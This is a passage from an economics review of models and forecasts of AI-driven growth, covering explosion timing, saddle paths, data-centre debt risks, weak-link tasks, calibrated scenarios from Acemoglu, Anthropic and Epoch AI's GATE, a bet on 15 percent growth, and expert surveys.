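Even with known parameters, uncertainty about the date does not shrink relative to the time left. In the doubling case, the standard deviation is always 37 percent of the expected time left. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is already shorter than that when the simulation begins.

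Uncertainty about r matters more than chance variation in the timing. Li and colleagues use a distribution for r with a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 26 percent chance that no explosion ever happens. If r is above one, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 7 percent chance that the wait exceeds ten years, because r may be only slightly above one.

A fixed delay before improvements come into use keeps capability from becoming infinite in finite time. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. If AI were a hundred times as capable as at the start, it would be ten thousand times as capable 6.4 months later and a hundred million times as capable after another 6.4. A delay of a year would stretch each step to about 25 months, leaving much more time to react.

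Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and the model leaves out setbacks and chip shortages. Its dates also depend on a return to research well above the 1 used in the earlier calibrations, and none of the events in the table would happen if the return were exactly 1.

### Overshooting and the saddle path

A burst of growth can also end without any limit on resources. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) models two stocks of knowledge, AI algorithms and general knowledge, each of which helps research on the other. As in the example of software and hardware, growth settles at a steady rate if diminishing returns outweigh spillovers. With β = 3.1 for general knowledge, β = 0.4 for AI, and spillovers of 0.8 in both directions, the product of the β values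 is 1.24, which exceeds the spillover product of 0.64. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, general knowledge ends up growing by 1.6 percent a year and AI by 5.2 percent.

Almeida and colleagues start the model from a small stock of AI knowledge and use official projections that US population growth will slow. AI research is easy at first and draws on a large body of general knowledge, so AI progress rises far above its long-run rate. Most of this surge takes place over about ten years. Other parameter values produce a smaller but longer surge.

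The rest of the adjustment is very slow. Near the steady path of the 1 percent example, the slower part of a disturbance has a half-life of about 87 years. In the simulation, AI knowledge still grows by 9 percent a year at the end of the century, even though its long-run growth rate has by then fallen below zero. An observer could easily mistake such an economy for one with permanently fast growth.

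The paper's introduction links overshooting to a saddle path, but the parameters in these simulations meet the paper's condition for an economy that settles from any starting point. A saddle path appears when existing algorithms make new ones easier to find, with β for AI at −0.4. If the number of researchers also shrinks by 1 percent a year, there is a steady state in which general knowledge grows by 0.2 percent and AI by 1.7 percent, but the economy reaches it only from starting points on a single line. On one side of that line growth explodes, and on the other it fades towards zero.

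A single shock can then decide the outcome. With AI progress of 3 percent a year and general knowledge growing near its steady rate, this economy would explode. If it suddenly lost two thirds of its researchers, AI progress would drop to about 1.2 percent a year and then die out. The example shows that a temporary loss can have permanent effects even when knowledge never wears out, though nothing suggests that the real economy is at such a threshold.

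### When the money for computing stops

Growth models usually assume that savings turn into machines without interruption, but AI companies increasingly build data centres with borrowed money. In November 2026, the Bank of England said the largest data-centre builders would issue more than $305 billion of debt this year, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion, and that a cut in expected AI revenue could put the companies under strain.

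The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that forecasts of AI companies' earnings depend partly on continued access to finance. Lenders, in turn, rely on those forecasts. A loss of confidence could therefore become self-fulfilling by stopping construction, even if the technology worked as well as before.

How much a halt would slow AI research depends on the loop strength. Suppose companies add no chips or staff for two years, their existing chips keep working, and algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. With β = 1, the pace after those two years would be:

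| Loop strength within AI research | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold |
| 1.2 | 7-fold |

Without growing inputs from outside, progress slows below the threshold, but above it research would keep accelerating on the chips companies already own, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments weakened the feedback loop. Either way, a stock of chips that had been growing 3.3-fold a year would be about one-eleventh of its planned size after two years without growth, and later growth at the old rate would not close the gap.

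LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that a hypothetical sharp fall in AI shares could also cut British output by up to 2.2 percentage points. A fall that large would be a serious recession, but far from a collapse. The damage has been small so far. World Journal reports limited spillovers to other markets in November, although companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week.

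### Losing one essential task

The most damaging shocks may hit something that looks unimportant in the national accounts. Jones's examples are the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print advanced chips.

The table shows how much output falls when the economy loses part of a group of tasks that accounts for 2 percent of costs, with all other tasks fixed. It extends the earlier example of lost software to other losses and elasticities.

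| Elasticity between tasks (ε) | Half of the group lost | 90% lost | 99% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 51% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% | 66% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Halving the group does little damage at any elasticity. Elasticity makes a large difference only when almost nothing is left, so modest reserves are very valuable if tasks are complements. With ε = 0.3, for example, a backup that keeps half of an essential service running prevents nearly all of the loss.

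How long the damage lasts depends on how quickly people can rebuild what was lost. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because in the case with ε = 0.3 and 90 percent lost, the damaged tasks' share of income would jump from 2 to about 81 percent. Even so, a company can restore software from a backup within days, while a destroyed factory for chip-printing machines might take years to replace.

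AI could make such damage more likely, and an attacker would need to break only one link to cause it. Jones warns that someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Some losses are irreversible, above all deaths. Jones values each life at $10 million, a figure commonly used in American policy analysis. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5 percent of output a year to remove it. The calculation assumes the spending would succeed, and Jones notes that a complete answer also has to include how effective it is.

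## What do calibrated models predict for the next decade?

A calibrated model assigns numerical values to its parameters, so it can make dated forecasts. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to more than 20 percent a year. Most of this variation comes from a few assumptions about how much work AI will do, how soon, at what cost, and with how much capital.

### One formula, two answers

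In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise TFP over ten years, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. As MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows, both papers used the same formula:

gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
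|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

With Acemoglu's inputs, AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. Labour makes up about half of the cost of those tasks, so total costs fall by 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times as large because they are more optimistic about every input, and these differences multiply together.

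*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' different inputs to different views of the same generation of AI. Acemoglu considers most exposed tasks either low in value or not yet possible to automate reliably, while Aghion and Bunel start from estimates of what GPT-4 could do with additional software. Newer systems can do more, so the lower inputs are harder to defend for a whole decade.

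The formula also has no feedback loop. It adds up one-time savings on a fixed list of tasks, so we can't use it to determine whether growth would accelerate. It is a reasonable approximation when the savings are small, but it leaves out the extra machines that automation requires and any effect of AI on research.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues build a larger model around a similar formula. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* credits the work to the company's economics team, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Anton Korinek and co-author Peter McCrory as Anthropic economists. Anthropic gains if investors expect AI to have large effects. However, the working paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and lists all its inputs, so readers can change them.

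The model divides each task into instances, such as a single contract review. A person can do an instance alone or with AI's help, or AI can do it alone. Tasks are complements, with ε = 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work mainly in other occupations, such as construction or care, and finding it takes time.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI doing or assisting 1.4 percent of the work people did before AI. They differ in what happens by the start of 2030.

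| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
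| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, so almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level. Unemployment is high partly because wages adjust slowly. If wages were fully flexible, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages would fall by 42 percent.

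TFP rises by only 13 percent in the extreme scenario, less than half as much as GDP. Most of the remaining growth comes from investment, because AI needs chips, buildings and power to take over people's work. The capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

Research contributes almost nothing by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher even in the extreme scenario. The model assumes that research spending rises in proportion to GDP, and it uses roughly the one-third return to research from the second section. A 32 percent larger budget therefore eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of that gain comes after 2030. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound because the model leaves out important feedback between research and automation. Anthropic also expects that the extreme scenario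 would require AI that improves itself. The model therefore implicitly assumes self-improvement in what it says AI can do, and its equations do not explain it.

Growth of 15 percent in this model comes from AI spreading rapidly through a limited set of tasks. It is not explosive in the strict sense, because growth would slow again once AI did nearly all cognitive work. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to double about every nine or ten months from mid-2026 to 2030. The substantial scenario requires a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest one every 28 months.

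### When capital is scarce

Korinek and colleagues also test what happens if investors can't supply enough capital. In their main scenarios, they assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental cost of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. The next table shows the extreme scenario with values other than 3 percent.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its rental cost | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage | Labour's share |
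|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% |

Scarce capital slows growth, but it matters even more for wages. A short formula from the model shows why:

change in wages ≈ share of work done with AI × cost saving − ⅔ × rise in the rental cost of capital

The cost saving, measured in logarithms, is 0.45 in the substantial scenario. If capital were plentiful, wages would rise by 12 percent × 0.45, or 5.4 percent. But the rental cost of capital rises by about 4.5 percent, which lowers the wage gain by 3 percentage points to 2.4 percent, close to the full model's 2.1. Labour loses most when AI takes over a lot of work but saves little on each task, because automation then makes capital expensive without making the economy much richer. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers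 would use up 84 percent of the gain.

The value of 3 is higher than past saving behaviour would suggest for a five-year period. Korinek and colleagues justify it by arguing that the world market can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. That has been true so far, but the extreme scenario needs much more capital. In addition, households in the model don't demand higher returns when they expect to be richer, whereas those in Fernández-Villaverde's simulation do. Adding this behaviour could raise the cost of capital substantially, so the top row of the table deserves more attention than its place in a robustness test suggests.

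### Why GATE gives faster growth

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (2025), is from the research group Epoch AI. Investors in the model buy chips and pay for research, which lets AI do more tasks and increases the number of AI workers. This raises output, which funds more investment. GATE calculates the path of AI progress from investment, whereas Korinek and colleagues choose it in advance.

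Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI also does or assists 30 percent of people's work, but annual growth peaks at 15 percent and GDP ends up only 32 percent higher. Much of the difference comes from how abundant AI labour becomes.

GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6. At that value, the Baumol formula from the section on weak links implies that unlimited AI labour in 30 percent of tasks would multiply output by about 2.5, once people had moved to the remaining tasks and capital had caught up. Over five years, that is 20 percent growth a year. If people could not move, output would rise by about 70 percent. The Anthropic Institute's model has a similar elasticity but assumes that AI cuts the cost of a task by only about half and that capital becomes more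 expensive.

GATE also leaves out slow adoption. It counts a task as automated when AI becomes able to do it, while Korinek and colleagues count only the work for which people use AI. In their extreme scenario, AI could help with half of all work, but people use it for only 60 percent of that half.

Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They added three factors to the model that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and displaced workers can't switch tasks. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent around full automation. They conclude that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected.

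GATE's investment figures are a reason for caution. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output. Adding the first two brakes lowers this to 15 percent. Wachter and Wachter (2026) put capital spending by the five firms that lead AI construction at $155 billion in 2022 and forecast $755 billion for 2026. Even the 2026 figure is less than 1 percent of world output. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or they face obstacles much larger than those Epoch AI added to the model.

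Wachter and Wachter work backward from the same spending to infer what investors believe. In their model, the spending makes sense if investors expect rare booms that each multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This method doesn't require guessing which tasks AI can do, but it measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

GATE could also underestimate growth, because it leaves out general technological progress and the possibility that AI software improves rapidly without large investments in chips. But it also omits the cost of robots and the slow spread of new technology, which would lower its predictions, and these omissions probably matter more over the next ten years.

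### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to become far more capable but doubt that the economy will grow as fast as many in the industry predict. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Imas also works for an AI company. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduces him as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

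They recommend thinking about how rich the economy would become before choosing a growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6 percent is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Their baseline would itself be a great acceleration, well above the 2.5 percent growth that Jones and Tonetti's simulation of past patterns reaches by 2075.

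Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on goods that need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

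If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, there would be only a 17 percent chance that all of them held. But they are not independent. For example, an AI system that can automate research could also help automate the rest of the economy.

Double-digit growth does not require all five assumptions. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth is 15 percent with almost no contribution from research and no advances in robots. The fully automated economy in the third section also grew at a double-digit rate with fixed technology. A few years of such growth are possible without the last assumption, though it would make growth faster and longer-lasting.

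The second assumption is also weaker than it looks. In the Baumol model, growth can reach 10 percent if automation is fast enough, even though people keep spending a large part of their income on human work. Cyberattacks would have to cause large losses year after year to hold growth down, because a single loss of a tenth of output would set a fast-growing economy back by less than a year.

The main remaining dispute is over the first assumption, the speed of automation across the whole economy, and the investment needed to pay for it. Moll and Imas suggest, with good reason, that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, where AI spreads unusually fast. Anthropic's faster progress in AI research, for instance, is weak evidence of how soon hospitals or building firms will reorganise their work.

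Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* predates this dispute but offers a reply. Epoch AI argues that automation could take as long as forty years and still greatly accelerate growth, because when tasks are complements, automating the last ones brings especially large gains. It also argues that regulation would probably delay automation rather than stop it, because the rewards of automating are so large. But it accepts that growth might not reach 30 percent if a quarter of all tasks still needed human supervision because AI could not be trusted with them.

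That reply supports the view that growth will be fast at some point this century, which Epoch AI gives roughly even odds. It does little to show that such growth will arrive by 2040. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so both sides could be right.

### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet on the forecast. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

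At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Presumably one side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower. The bet covers only part of the disagreement, because growth of 12 percent a year would refute the 4 to 5 percent baseline but Moll would still win.

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would probably settle the bet in 2030. Its growth rate of 15.4 percent is a change in logarithms, equal to an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent in total and slightly more than 16 percent per person.

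### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent track records (superforecasters) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants first forecast US growth overall, then forecast it separately under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

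In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenario describes what AI can do, so participants had to judge for themselves how quickly people would adopt it. On average, economists gave the scenario a 14 percent probability.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
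|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecasts are higher than most official and private ones, which cluster around 2 percent, but even their forecast for rapid progress is far below 10 percent. The gap with the Anthropic Institute is partly because the survey asked for five-year averages, while the Institute's headline 15 percent is for a single year. Averaged over the five years to 2030, growth in the Institute's scenarios is about 2.3 percent (modest), 3.6 percent (substantial) and 8 percent (extreme). The economists' forecast for rapid progress is therefore close to the substantial scenario.

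Economists most often explained their low forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, pointing to electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These reasons make sense for 2030 but are less convincing for the late 2040s, almost twenty years after machines could do most work better than people. The forecasts are also very uncertain, which the median doesn't show. When Karger and colleagues combine the economists' full ranges for that period, they find a 10 percent chance that growth exceeds 8.4 percent.

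Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample included only two economists from the survey's group of very well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts, but it can't correct for every difference between respondents and non-respondents. The survey also closed before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

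Disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from views of how fast AI would improve. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs, which may be why they remain far apart even when they have incentives to agree. More evidence of AI progress may therefore do little on its own to bring their growth forecasts closer together.

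Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They then used their model to turn each person's answers into a growth rate. The median was 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Asking people about AI's effects on tasks may produce higher forecasts than asking them about GDP directly, although the two surveys also differ in timing and in the period they cover.

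### Tests on economic data

William Nordhaus proposed a way to test for an approaching growth explosion without forecasting AI. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) derives signs that should appear in economic data if computers were becoming good enough substitutes for other inputs to make growth accelerate. Nordhaus concluded that such an explosion was not near. The table updates three of the signs for the United States, taking productivity from Karger and colleagues and the shares of income in private business from Jones and Tonetti.

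| Sign | Recent data | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth averaged 1.0% a year over the five years to 2025 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 | Yes |
| Computers earn a growing share of income | 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% in recent years | No |

Capital's share of income would rise in an economy moving toward full automation, but most of the observed rise happened before companies began to use AI widely, and greater market power could have caused part of it. Faster productivity growth would be stronger evidence of such a move. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and no increase of that size is visible yet.

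AI has so far affected output mainly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money pays for imported equipment. Furman puts the total at about 0.6 percent when he includes the extra spending that came with higher share prices. He considers the evidence for productivity gains debatable. Bank of America is more optimistic about the future, but according to Fortune (2026) it also finds a small effect in the economy so far, only 0.1 percent.

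Much of the American investment is spent on other countries' exports. According to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026), world trade grew by 8.3 percent between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown by only 4.6 percent without trade in AI goods.

A boom in data-centre construction raises GDP whether or not the finished centres make workers more productive, so the resulting growth is weak evidence for a feedback loop. The IMF's main forecast assumes that the boom fades. In its alternative scenarios, a longer boom causes less inflation if it raises productivity, and lower growth and higher prices if it doesn't.

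We also can't tell from current data which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is closest to the truth, because GDP differs by only a few tenths of a percent between them up to mid-2026. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.
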